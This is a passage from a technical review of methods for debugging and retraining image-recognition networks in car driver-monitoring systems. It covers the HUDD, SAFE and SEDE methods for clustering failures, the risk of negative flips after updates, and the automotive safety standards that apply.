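| Cluster | What the images share | Suggested defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pupil barely visible, unlikely face position | Engineers cannot stop the simulator from producing such faces | Improve the simulator |
| C2 | Pupil barely visible, eye closed | No class for closed eyes | Add an output class |
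| C3 and C4 | Gaze angle close to the boundary between two classes | Too few borderline images in the training set | Retrain on more of them |
| C5 | Eye looking straight ahead | No "middle centre" class | Add an output class |

C1 and C2 share their most obvious feature, a hidden pupil, but need different remedies. An engineer who labelled both "pupil not visible" would describe the images correctly but still not know what to fix.

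Retraining is the suggested remedy only for C3 and C4, and it may not be enough even for them. Eyes on either side of a class boundary look almost identical, so some errors will remain there however many images engineers add. The defect might equally be the decision to divide a continuous angle into eight classes. More images would not help with C5, because none of the existing labels fits the images in that cluster.

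### Testing whether clusters share a feature

A simulator records the settings behind each image, so researchers can check whether the images in a cluster are alike without relying on anyone's impression. Fahmy and colleagues measured how much less a setting varies within a cluster than across all the failures:

variance reduction = 1 − (variance in the cluster / variance across all failures)

If the failures are spread evenly over head angles from 160 to 220 degrees, their variance is 300. A cluster spread evenly from 210 to 220 degrees has a variance of about 8, a reduction of 97%.

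With HUDD, the variance of at least one setting fell by half or more in all the gaze and head-pose clusters, 96% of the face-landmark clusters and 57% of the drowsiness clusters. The share of clusters with a reduction of at least 90% ranged from 29% for drowsiness to 93% for gaze.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering*, applied the same measure to SAFE. The median share of clusters that met the 90% threshold was 100% for gaze and drowsiness and 90% for head pose. The single face-landmark run also gave 90%. HUDD did better on head pose at the 80% threshold, which 100% of its clusters met, compared with a median of 92% for SAFE. Attaoui and colleagues consider this difference insignificant, but they tested only whether SAFE was better.

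Part of SAFE's advantage on the drowsiness network comes from producing nearly twice as many clusters as HUDD, since smaller groups tend to vary less. Small groups can also pass the 50% threshold by chance. The list includes 13 settings and derived measurements for the eye simulator. If these were independent and followed bell curves, a random group of 15 images would halve the variance of at least one of them about 58% of the time. The chance is lower for settings that are spread evenly, as several of these are. Passing the 90% threshold is much more convincing, since a random group of that size would almost never do so.

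### Testing whether the feature is a plausible cause

A cluster could pass the variance test because all its images have the same lighting, even if lighting has no effect on the network. Fahmy and colleagues therefore listed "unsafe values", the values of certain settings at which they expected a network to fail. These include the boundaries between gaze classes, a head turned fully to one side and a pupil hidden by the eyelid. They counted a cluster as explanatory if one of these settings had a variance reduction of at least 50% and its average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value.

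Attaoui and colleagues repeated this test for SAFE and added a second, which counts the unsafe values captured by at least one cluster. The SAFE figures are medians of ten runs.

| Network | Explanatory clusters, HUDD | Explanatory clusters, SAFE | Unsafe values covered, HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 13 of 15 (87%) | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Drowsiness | 8 of 14 (57%) | 100% | 50% | 64% |
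| Head pose | 15 of 17 (88%) | 90% | 60% | 80% |

(Elsewhere, the HUDD paper gives 16 gaze clusters. It does not explain what happened to the other one.)

A cluster can easily pass the explanatory test by chance. For angles, "close" means within a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring unsafe values, so half of every such interval counts as close. A head-pose cluster with a narrow range of both vertical and horizontal angles would have a 75% chance of passing even if it were unrelated to the unsafe values. Of HUDD's 17 head-pose clusters, 15 passed, but about 13 would be expected to pass by chance if all 17 had such narrow ranges.

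The list of unsafe values is also a guess about where networks fail. For head pose, it includes 0 degrees, a face looking straight ahead, which is not a difficult case. The group's 2023 comparison left that value out. It also found no failures near another listed value, a vertical head angle of −88 degrees, so HUDD and SAFE had nothing to cluster there.

The clusters that failed the test can be as informative as those that passed. HUDD's two unexplained head-pose clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, which were not on the list. Teeth stand out in a grey picture and did not appear in the training images. Fahmy and colleagues consider them a plausible cause, but did not test this by closing the mouths in the images and running the network again.

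HUDD's coverage has a gap that matters for safety. For the gaze detector, HUDD produced a cluster for heads turned fully to the right but none for heads turned fully to the left, or for heads looking far up or down. Fahmy and colleagues had used turned heads to show how a high average accuracy can hide a dangerous weakness. In the run that Attaoui and colleagues describe in detail, SAFE covered all 14 values on the gaze list.

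### Testing whether people notice the feature

These tests use the simulator's settings, but an engineer sees only the images. Attaoui and colleagues therefore gave 19 doctoral students an online questionnaire. Each student saw 5, 10 and 15 random images from three SAFE clusters, one from each of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. For each cluster, they chose the shared feature from a list of descriptions, such as "The eyes are abnormally open", or "None of the above".

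With 5 images per cluster, 89% of the answers were correct, compared with 84% with 10 images and 74% with 15. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 19 students, the fall from 89% to 74% is a difference of three answers. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger sets are more tiring to look at and more likely to include an image that doesn't fit. They conclude that five images are enough.

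The descriptions came from the unsafe values, so the students were choosing among causes that the researchers had already thought of, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted. Engineers looking at the clusters with visible teeth would have no such list, though they would know more about driver monitoring than the students did. The questionnaire gives decent evidence that people can recognise a common feature in five images, but it does not test whether they can tell a cause from a coincidence.

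### Creating failures with known causes

The image alterations that Attaoui and colleagues used to create failures for their 2023 comparison come closest to the formal definition of a root cause. The networks had handled the images correctly before the alterations, so these must be a cause of the failures.

They used nine alterations:

- a hand in front of the face
- a mask over the nose and mouth
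- sunglasses
- eyeglasses
- random noise
- blur
- darkness
- a shrunken image with a black border
- an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat

Not every alteration suits every network. A mask, for example, makes no sense on a road image. The researchers used 29 combinations of network and cause. For each network, they used the same number of images for every cause, between 20 and 90, and mixed in the same number of ordinary failures.

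The comparison covered 99 pipelines. Each used one of 11 methods for turning images into numbers, one of three options for compressing those numbers (none, principal component analysis or UMAP) and one of three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). The 11 methods were four networks pre-trained on everyday photographs, the same four after further training on the test images, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images), and two kinds of heatmap.

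The evaluation used two measures, purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common added cause. Coverage is the share of added causes that are present in at least 90% of the images in some cluster. If 18 of a cluster's 20 images are blurred, its purity is 90%, which is just enough for blur to count as covered. The purity figures leave out clusters that contain only ordinary failures.

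The recommended pipeline, which uses an unmodified VGG16, UMAP and DBSCAN, averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. It differs from SAFE mainly in compressing the numbers with UMAP. The table compares it with three alternatives that also use UMAP. A rare cause here is one that accounts for less than 18% of the failures, as explained below.

| Source of numbers and clustering algorithm | Purity | Causes covered, of 29 | Clusters | Purity for rare causes | Coverage of rare causes |
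|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 94% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 87% | 71% |
| Inception-V3, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 91% | 82% |
| VGG16, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 70% | 46% |

The three DBSCAN versions performed similarly, but VGG16 came out ahead because of its results on rare causes. ResNet-50 gave slightly purer clusters than VGG16, and Inception-V3 covered every cause. VGG16 missed only one cause, which was among the five for the seat-occupancy network. Its purity was also lowest on that network, at 79.7%.

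Further training on the test images made the clusters worse. Those images did not include the added causes, so the networks probably adapted to ordinary differences between eyes or heads and lost features that had helped to detect blur or a strange object.

The recommended pipeline also splits each cause into about six clusters on average, with 174 clusters for 28 causes. The head-pose network alone has 77 clusters. Engineers would therefore have to notice when several clusters show the same problem. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that engineers would save 91% of the work of looking at every image, but they assume that viewing a whole cluster as an animation takes no longer than viewing one picture. If engineers viewed five pictures per cluster, they would look at up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, saving about 56% of the work.

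### Rare causes

To test rare causes, the researchers built ten new sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures in its set, the median share. The recommended pipeline had 100% purity and 100% coverage for frequent causes, but 94% purity and 85% coverage for infrequent ones.

A cause behind 17% of the failures is not very rare. The recommended pipeline's coverage stayed above 90% for causes that made up between 5% and 20% of failures, but none of the pipelines did well below 5%. Five percent of the gaze detector's full set of 5,371 failures is about 270 images, so a cause could affect many images and still fall below 5%. However, whether DBSCAN finds a group depends on how many similar images are close together, not on their share of the total. The test sets were much smaller than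 the gaze detector's full set, and 5% of one could be only a handful of images. A group of 200 similar failures might therefore be easier to find than these results suggest.

### Are added causes easier to separate than natural ones?

Added causes are easy to separate for several reasons. Every blurred image has the same strong blur, with a radius of 30 pixels, and every shrunken image has a black border. Each altered image also has only one added cause, whereas a natural failure may result from a turned head and a shadow together. Natural causes can also vary continuously. For example, there is no gap between gaze angles near a class boundary and those further away where a clustering algorithm could divide them.

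Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on failures already in the test sets of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. They defined the causes of these failures with a list of unsafe values like the one above. The recommended pipeline covered all of these causes, but its average purity was 87%, compared with 97% for added causes on the same three networks.

Even these figures probably overstate the pipeline's performance, because the rules were looser. A cluster now counted as covering its most common cause, with no 90% minimum. The researchers also left out failures that matched nothing on the list, which removed 8% of the gaze failures, 44% of the drowsiness failures and 45% of the head-pose failures. In real use, engineers would have to cluster those images too, and the images may include the most interesting failures, since nobody had predicted them.

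The purity figure for drowsiness is particularly uninformative because 279 of the 283 failures left for that network belonged to the same category, eyes whose pupil lies well beyond the eyelid. Putting all 283 images in a single cluster would have given a purity of 98.6%.

The ranking of the methods also changed. HUDD's heatmaps, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, produced the purest clusters of natural failures, although they covered only 91% of the causes. Tests with blur and masks are therefore a poor guide to which method will produce the purest clusters of a network's existing failures.

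### From a cluster to a rule

Neither HUDD nor SAFE states in words or numbers what the images in a cluster have in common. An engineer may notice that a face is turned and miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* presents SEDE, which describes each cluster as a logical rule about simulator settings. SEDE is meant for failures on real photographs, where nobody recorded the head angle or the position of the lamp. It works as follows:

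1. HUDD clusters the photographs on which the network fails.
2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm called PaiR searches for simulator settings that produce 25 varied images belonging to it. An image belongs if its heatmap is at least as close to that of the cluster's most central photograph as the heatmap of the cluster's most distant photograph is.
3. Another search looks for images close to these 25 on which the network fails.
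4. A further search starts from each failing image and looks for a very similar one that the network handles correctly.
5. A rule-learning algorithm called PART compares the settings of the failing and passing images and finds conditions that separate them.
6. The simulator generates more images that match the rule, and engineers use them to retrain the network.

The images in step 2 have to vary because a search can get stuck on irrelevant details. If all 25 faces had blue eyes, the rule might include eye colour even though it makes no difference to the network.

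PART produces an ordered list, and the first line that applies to an image decides the prediction. An example from the head-pose network has five lines:

1. If the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. If it is turned less than 13.34 degrees, the network is correct.
3. If it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30, the network fails.
4. If it is tilted 60 degrees or less, the network is correct.
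5. Otherwise, the network fails.

Put more simply, the rule is that the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned at least 13.34 degrees and tilted more than 60. The condition "turned more than 30" can be dropped because the last line also predicts failure for smaller turns. An engineer can use such a rule to estimate how often drivers hold their heads in these positions, which is much harder to do from a folder of pictures.

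### How close SEDE comes to a causal test

SEDE improves on clustering because it compares failures with similar images that the network handles correctly. A feature common to both groups, such as the white coats in the doctor example, does not help to tell them apart, so PART tends to leave it out.

However, SEDE then puts back some of the features that PART left out. If the heads look up in all the failing images and all the passing ones, PART leaves out the vertical angle because it doesn't separate the two groups. SEDE still adds the condition "looking up", with a range set by the lowest and highest angles among the failing images. This is sensible because the failures may occur only when the head is raised, and the searches did not look far enough from the cluster to find out. But an engineer reading the finished rule cannot tell which conditions separate failures from successes and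 which only describe the images that SEDE generated.

A failing image and its passing neighbour may also differ in several settings at once. The simpler of the study's two simulators has 13 settings and the more detailed one has 23, while each rule comes from at most 25 failing and 25 passing images. That is not much data for a threshold as precise as 50.34 degrees. A direct causal test would take a failing image with the head turned 55 degrees, turn the head back to 45, leave everything else alone and run the network again. Doing this for each condition in the rule would show which ones matter. SEDE does not include this test, although the simulator makes it possible.

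According to the study, SEDE's rules describe conditions in which a network's accuracy drops by up to 80%. This is good evidence that the rules predict failures in simulated images. Whether they also explain failures in the original photographs depends on HUDD's premise that failures with similar heatmaps have similar causes. The 2023 comparison gives reason to doubt that premise for some causes, and Attaoui and colleagues suggest running SEDE on the clusters from their recommended pipeline instead. SEDE would then need a new way to decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster, because it currently uses heatmaps.

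The evidence from real photographs is also narrow. For head pose, the researchers used 1,000 close-up pictures of two people, with one person for training and the other for testing. A rule learned from failures on these pictures may partly describe one person's face.

A rule can only include things that the simulator controls. The simpler simulator has settings for the camera, the lamp, the head angles and the choice of face model, but none for blur, sunglasses or an open mouth. If visible teeth caused the network's errors, SEDE might describe the problem in terms of certain face models, or miss it.

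The searches are also slow. They took about 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and 400 with the detailed one, which takes 100 seconds to draw an image. The head-pose network trained on the detailed simulator had 11 clusters, so searching them one after another would take about six months. A different search algorithm might shorten this. With the detailed simulator, an existing method, DeepNSGA-II, found images in 50 hours that were about as varied as those PaiR found in 200 hours.

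## Choosing new images and retraining the network

After clustering the failures, HUDD and SAFE search the improvement set for new images that resemble the failures in each cluster. The Luxembourg group calls the selected images the unsafe set because it uses "unsafe" for images that make a network fail. The label is only a prediction, because the network may handle some of these images correctly and its failures on the others may be harmless.

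After people label the unsafe set, the software adds it to the original training set. Retraining uses both sets so that the network doesn't get worse on inputs it already handles.

### How many images each cluster gets

Every new image is closer to one cluster than to the others, even if the network has no trouble with it. Distance alone therefore cannot separate unsafe images from safe ones, so Fahmy and colleagues set a quota for each cluster:

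quota for cluster *i* = (T × s) × (1 − accuracy) × nᵢ/n

Here T is the number of test images, and nᵢ/n is cluster *i*'s share of all failures. The selection factor *s* reflects how many images people are able to label, and was 0.3 in the experiments. For the gaze detector, the total is 132,630 × 0.3 × 0.0405, or about 1,611 images. The actual unsafe set had 1,615, and rounding each of the 16 quotas up to a whole image would explain the difference.

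The number of test images multiplied by the error rate is the number of failures, so each cluster's quota is 30% of its size. A cluster of 1,000 failures gets 300 new images, and a cluster of 40 gets 12. The size of the improvement set doesn't affect the quota.

The formula assumes that the network is as accurate on the improvement set as on the test set, and that the causes of failure occur in the same proportions in both. Fahmy and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable if engineers collect both sets in the same way. Their results can be used to check the first assumption, because for one of their comparison methods they labelled random images from the improvement set and counted the failures.

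| Network | Failure rate on the test set | Failure rate on random new images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Drowsiness | 12.0% | 27.1% |
| Head pose | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| Face landmarks | 55.0% | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 15.9% | 26.8% |

The assumption is false for all six networks. At the head-pose network's failure rate of 2.6%, the improvement set of 4,700 images contained only about 124 failures, but the unsafe set had 481 images. Even a perfect selection method would have had to fill about three quarters of the unsafe set with images that the network already got right. The published results give the size of each unsafe set but not how many of its images made the network fail, which would be the most direct test of the selection.

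### How HUDD and SAFE fill the quotas

HUDD measures the distance from a new image to a cluster as the distance between the image's heatmap and the heatmap of the nearest failure in the cluster. In the first round, it assigns each image to its nearest cluster if there is room, starting with the images that have the shortest distance to their nearest cluster. If the cluster is full, HUDD tries the image's second-nearest cluster in the next round.

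In the following invented example, the cluster of turned heads has a quota of one image and the cluster of lowered eyelids has a quota of two.

| New image | Distance to turned heads | Distance to lowered eyelids |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the first round, A fills the only place for turned heads, so B and D remain unassigned. C fills one of the two places for lowered eyelids. In the second round, B fills the other, and D is left out. The rounds are meant to limit the damage from a cluster that mixes several causes. Such a cluster may be the nearest one for many images, but once it is full, the remaining images can still go to the clusters where they belong.

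SAFE compares the appearance of the images instead and assigns each new image to the cluster with the nearest core point. It calculates the total number of images to select with the same formula as HUDD but divides them differently. A cluster that receives a tenth of the improvement set gets a tenth of the total, and SAFE takes the images closest to that cluster's core points.

A cluster's share therefore depends on how many new images look like it, including images that the network handles correctly. A cluster of 40 gaze failures would get 12 images from HUDD, but about 161 from SAFE if a tenth of the improvement set were assigned to it. If no new images are assigned to a cluster, SAFE selects none for it. Attaoui and colleagues count this as an advantage, because HUDD fills the cluster's quota anyway, so people may label useless images. But SAFE also has no maximum distance, so it selects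 the same total number of images even if none is much like a failure.

Failures that DBSCAN discards as noise have no core points, so SAFE does not look for new images like them. A rare failure that engineers never see in a cluster is therefore also left out of retraining, unless the new images for another cluster happen to cover it.

### Balancing the clusters and retraining

HUDD next duplicates randomly chosen images until every cluster has as many as the largest one. For the gaze detector, this increased the unsafe set from 1,615 images to 4,192, or 262 for each of the 16 clusters. A cluster that started with 12 images would end up with about 22 copies of each. The duplication is meant to give rare causes of failure as much weight as common ones. But copies add no new information, and the network may memorise those 12 images instead of learning what they have in common. SAFE's published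 procedure does not include this step.

Retraining starts from the network's existing weights. The gaze detector's new training set had 65,255 images, 6.4% of them from the unsafe set. Selecting the images and retraining took about ten hours of computing time per run, roughly as long as retraining on randomly selected images.

### Accuracy before and after retraining

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler methods that required people to label the same number of images. Both start with a random selection from the improvement set. The "failures only" method keeps the images that the network gets wrong, while the "random" method keeps them all. Both then duplicate images until they have as many as HUDD has after balancing. The table shows accuracy on the test set, averaged over ten runs of each method.

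| Network | Before | Failures only | Random | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.77% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 91.65% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 72.02% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.63% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.63% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

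(The figures for the two simpler methods come from the HUDD paper. The SAFE paper gives different "failures only" results for gaze direction, 95.23%, and eyeglasses, 97.04%. The second figure is identical to HUDD's result and may be a copying error.)

HUDD beat the better of the two simpler methods on every network, by margins from 0.30 points for traffic signs to 2.08 for drowsiness. SAFE beat HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94 points, and the difference was statistically significant on every network except the eyeglasses network.

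SAFE's largest lead over HUDD, on face landmarks, may be partly due to its larger unsafe set, which had 659 images compared with HUDD's 502. The quota formula gives only about 466. On four of the other networks, though, SAFE did better than HUDD with fewer labelled images.

Attaoui and colleagues attribute SAFE's lead to its core points, which can follow the shape of a long or curved cluster. They describe HUDD as selecting images near the centre of each cluster, but the HUDD paper describes a search for the nearest failure, which can follow a cluster of any shape. SAFE's lead may instead come from the features, the clustering algorithm or the way it divides the total between clusters.

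### How much of the gain comes from the selection

For face landmarks, random selection gained 28.84 points and HUDD gained 30.24, so choosing the images by cluster added only 1.40 points. Random selection achieved 92% of HUDD's gain for head pose and 97% for traffic signs and eyeglasses. Most of the improvement on these four networks therefore came from the new data or the additional training, not from the clusters.

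The head-pose results suggest that the additional training matters a lot. In an average run, the "failures only" method found 13 failures among its 481 random images and copied each about 55 times. It still gained 22.66 points, slightly more than the method that used all 481 images. It seems unlikely that the network learned so much about an unfamiliar face from 13 pictures. A simple check would be to continue training on the original images alone, but neither paper reports such a test.

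The selection method mattered more for the other two networks. For drowsiness, random selection achieved only two thirds of HUDD's gain. For gaze direction, both simpler methods made the network slightly worse, adding roughly 200 to 240 failures on the test set, while HUDD removed about 370 and SAFE about 1,050. The gaze detector is also the most accurate of the six networks and so the closest to a real product, which makes this the most encouraging result for HUDD and SAFE.

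Results also varied from run to run. For face landmarks and eyeglasses, a randomly chosen HUDD run would beat a randomly chosen run of the "random" method only about 60% of the time. For drowsiness, the HUDD run would win every time.

Fahmy and colleagues defend the small margins by noting that every percentage point may matter in a critical application, and that an accurate network has little room to improve. This is fair for the gaze detector, where SAFE removed about a fifth of all failures. But whether a percentage point matters for safety depends on which images account for it. Balancing is supposed to help with rare causes of failure, which barely affect overall accuracy, so the accuracy on each cluster before and after retraining would be more informative. The papers report only overall accuracy, measured on the same test set that supplied the failures for clustering.

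### The comparison with MODE

*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier method of choosing images for retraining, which deals with one poorly recognised class at a time. The method measures how important each unit in an inner layer is for correct answers and for wrong ones, and subtracts one set of scores from the other to find the units linked to the mistakes. It then scores new images by how strongly they activate the units that need more or less influence, and mixes the selected images with three times as many random ones.

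After retraining with HUDD, the eyeglasses network reached 97.04%, compared with 89% for MODE. This is weak evidence about which method selects images better, though Fahmy and colleagues take it as a sign of HUDD's potential. MODE's code was not available, so the 89% comes from MODE's original experiment, which used a different network and training set. Random selection reached 96.67% in HUDD's experiment and 84% in MODE's, so MODE improved on random selection by more (5 percentage points, against 0.37 for HUDD).

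MODE's experiments also showed that retraining only on failures can reduce accuracy. A network that read handwritten digits recognised the digit 1 with 81% accuracy. Adding all the misclassified images of that digit lowered this to 77%, whereas adding 500 images chosen by MODE and 1,500 random ones raised it to 91%. Ma and colleagues explain that a network trained on many failures, or many copies of one, learns features that are too specific to those images. Using too large a share of selected images caused the same problem. HUDD probably avoids it because the original training images greatly outnumber the duplicated ones.

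### Negative flips

A network can become more accurate overall and still get some images wrong that it used to get right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips. A positive flip is an image that the old network got wrong and the new one gets right. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images, and

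change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

HUDD's net improvement of about 370 images on the gaze detector could mean 370 positive flips and no negative ones, or 2,000 positive and 1,630 negative. The HUDD and SAFE papers do not report the number of flips, although counting them only requires comparing the outputs of the original and retrained networks on the same labelled test set. Engineers could also cluster the negative flips to see whether the images share a feature, such as a turned head.

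Researchers usually measure forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on older data. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) expresses this as the rate of new errors (negative flips) minus the rate of corrections (positive flips), so corrections can offset new errors. In its example, two updates have the same forgetting, but one causes negative flips on 10% of inputs and the other on 30%.

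Negative flips are common even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Yan and colleagues compared two such networks. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. In another test, doubling the number of training images per class reduced the error rate from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test images were negative flips. The new network therefore corrected the old one's errors on 8.91% of the images and introduced nearly half as many new errors.

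HUDD should cause fewer flips than this because it starts from the old weights and adds relatively few images. However, Yan and colleagues found that starting from the old weights does not eliminate negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate after training on the old and new data together, so keeping the original training set isn't enough either. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) studies flips in active learning, where software chooses which images people should label, which is close to what HUDD and SAFE do.

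A negative flip can be worse than an error the old network already made, because engineers may have designed the rest of the car around the old network's known weaknesses. For instance, if the old network was reliable on drivers with glasses, the car may have no backup when the new one fails on them.

### Reducing negative flips

Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which adds a penalty during training whenever the new network's scores differ from the old network's. For each image, the penalty is

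(1 + 5c) × ½ × (distance between the old and new scores)²

where *c* is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. Departing from a correct answer therefore costs six times as much as departing from a wrong one. When the old and new networks had the same design and training data, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate.

The method was less successful when the new network had more training data. It lowered the negative flip rate from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%. The new network misclassified fewer of the images that the old one had classified correctly, but it also corrected fewer of the old one's errors. This trade-off makes sense only if new errors are considerably more harmful than old ones.

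Another option is to average the outputs of several networks. With 16 networks in both the old and the new version, the negative flip rate fell to 1.70%, and the error rate fell too. But the car would have to run all 16 networks on every image. Weight interpolation, the method in the 2023 paper, instead combines the old and new weights in a single network. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two further approaches. One sets a maximum negative flip rate during training. The other keeps the old network in use and, for each input, chooses between the two networks' answers or combines them.

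Engineers could guard against negative flips more easily if they could predict them. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to occur on images where networks are uncertain, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested more signals on language models, including the model's confidence and how far its answer had shifted between versions, but none worked in every case. For now, the reliable way to find negative flips is to rerun the labelled test images through the new network, which finds only the flips among those images.

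Adding output classes makes the problem worse. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain that more classes leave less room between the existing ones, so a small shift can make a correct answer wrong. In their test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, ordinary training with additional classes produced a negative flip rate of 14.04% and raised the error rate on the original classes from 33.27% to 40.40%.

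Their method gives the new classes a fixed bonus during training and removes it afterwards. Because the old classes get no bonus, the network has to learn to separate them more clearly. The new network also learns from two others, the old one and one trained normally on all the classes. This reduced the negative flip rate to 9.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.15% to about 6% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 rate is still high, but adding a single class to the gaze detector's eight may be less disruptive.

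### When retraining is the wrong remedy

The gaze detector still needs the "middle centre" class, and retraining without it could do harm. If engineers retrain without first looking at the clusters, HUDD will collect more images of eyes looking straight ahead and may duplicate them to balance the clusters. The network would then train further on wrong labels, because no existing class fits these images. After adding the class, engineers still have to relabel the old images that belong in it before they can count negative flips fairly.

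Retraining also cannot recover information that an image doesn't contain. If the eyelid hides the pupil, a network trained on more such images can at best learn to guess the most likely gaze direction. A second camera at a different angle might capture the pupil. The safety standards that IEE follows also list using different types of sensors as a possible countermeasure.

If another sensor is impractical, engineers can narrow the operational design domain. For example, they could specify that the gaze detector works only up to a certain head angle. The car would then need to detect when the driver's head is beyond that angle and respond safely, such as by treating a fully turned head as a sign of distraction without consulting the gaze network. The network would still make errors, but the car would not rely on its output where it is known to be weak.

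A related solution is to let the network decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* presents ReFrain, a method for models that process images and text. ReFrain either gives the answer of a single model or abstains. It sets the threshold for abstaining by checking on separate images how many correct answers would be lost. A gaze detector using this method could report that it cannot detect the pupil. It would not give any new wrong answers, but if it abstained too often, the distraction warning would be of little use.

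Sometimes the images and classes are fine but the network's design is inadequate. If retraining doesn't improve accuracy enough, Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to change the design, for example by adding layers.

### Changing the weights directly

Some methods try to repair the weights without collecting new images. Apricot trains several networks on different parts of the data, then moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that do better and away from those that do worse. Fahmy and colleagues say it improves accuracy by less than 2%. AI-Lancet looks for the part of an image that causes an error, traces it to particular units, and reverses or adjusts those units.

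IDNN, a more recent method from the 2024 ISSTA software-testing conference, finds and isolates the very small set of units responsible for a problem. In tests on five datasets, it outperformed earlier methods at repairing three kinds of defect: classes that the network recognises poorly, unfair treatment of groups, and hidden triggers planted by an attacker.

Direct repair could help when new images are scarce or expensive to label. But like HUDD, it requires access to the network's internals, and it does not show engineers which situations are unsafe. A unit that contributes to errors on turned heads may also help with faces looking straight ahead, so a repaired network needs the same check for negative flips as a retrained one.

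## What the automotive safety standards ask for

After retraining a network and raising its test score, engineers still have to show that the car is acceptably safe. Automotive safety standards describe how to do this, but they do not set a minimum accuracy for neural networks. Engineers have to document how they derived each requirement for the network from a possible harm, and how they chose the images that test it. Most of the standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

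### Five standards and their gaps

| Standard | Edition | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Systems that work as designed but not well enough |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm from poor performance or an incomplete specification, without a fault | Malfunctions, and much of the detail specific to AI |
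| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Hazard analysis for the vehicle |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Automated driving systems as a whole | Driver assistance |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The assurance case (a structured safety argument backed by evidence) for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Driver assistance, and fixed pass marks |

Under ISO 26262, engineers first identify how a malfunction could hurt someone, then give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, the level determines how rigorous the development must be, and every requirement derived from the hazard inherits that level.

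ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip changing one of the gaze detector's weights. It does not apply when the detector misreads a turned head while all the hardware and code work as intended. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) pointed out that some of the standard's process requirements also cannot apply to neural networks. For example, engineers measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests have run. A network runs nearly all of its code on every image, so a single test image would score close to 100%.

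ISO 21448 covers failures such as the gaze detector misreading a turned head. ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the performance. The detector's missing "middle centre" class is an insufficiency of specification, and its errors on turned heads are an insufficiency of performance. A circumstance that brings out the weakness, such as a driver looking over one shoulder, is a triggering condition. ISO calls it a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can have this effect. That term fits a circumstance that an engineer has identified only by looking through a cluster of failures.

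ISO gives the example of a camera that watches the driver of a car with a highway assistant. Harm occurs only if the assistant steers wrongly while the driver is not paying attention and the camera fails to detect this. Misreading the driver's gaze therefore removes a protection against the danger but does not create the danger by itself.

The three events may also be connected. Suppose the steering goes wrong once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses 4% of inattentive moments. If the events are unrelated, they coincide about once in 500,000 hours. If instead the steering fails only in low sun, when the camera also misses half of the inattentive moments, they coincide once in 40,000 hours. A cluster of low-sun failures could therefore matter far more than its share of the errors suggests.

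ISO 21448 also distinguishes hazardous scenarios that engineers have identified from those they have not. Clustering mostly helps with the first kind, by grouping unexplained failures into a named situation that engineers can test. For situations missing from the test set, engineers need other evidence, such as a long test drive without hazardous behaviour.

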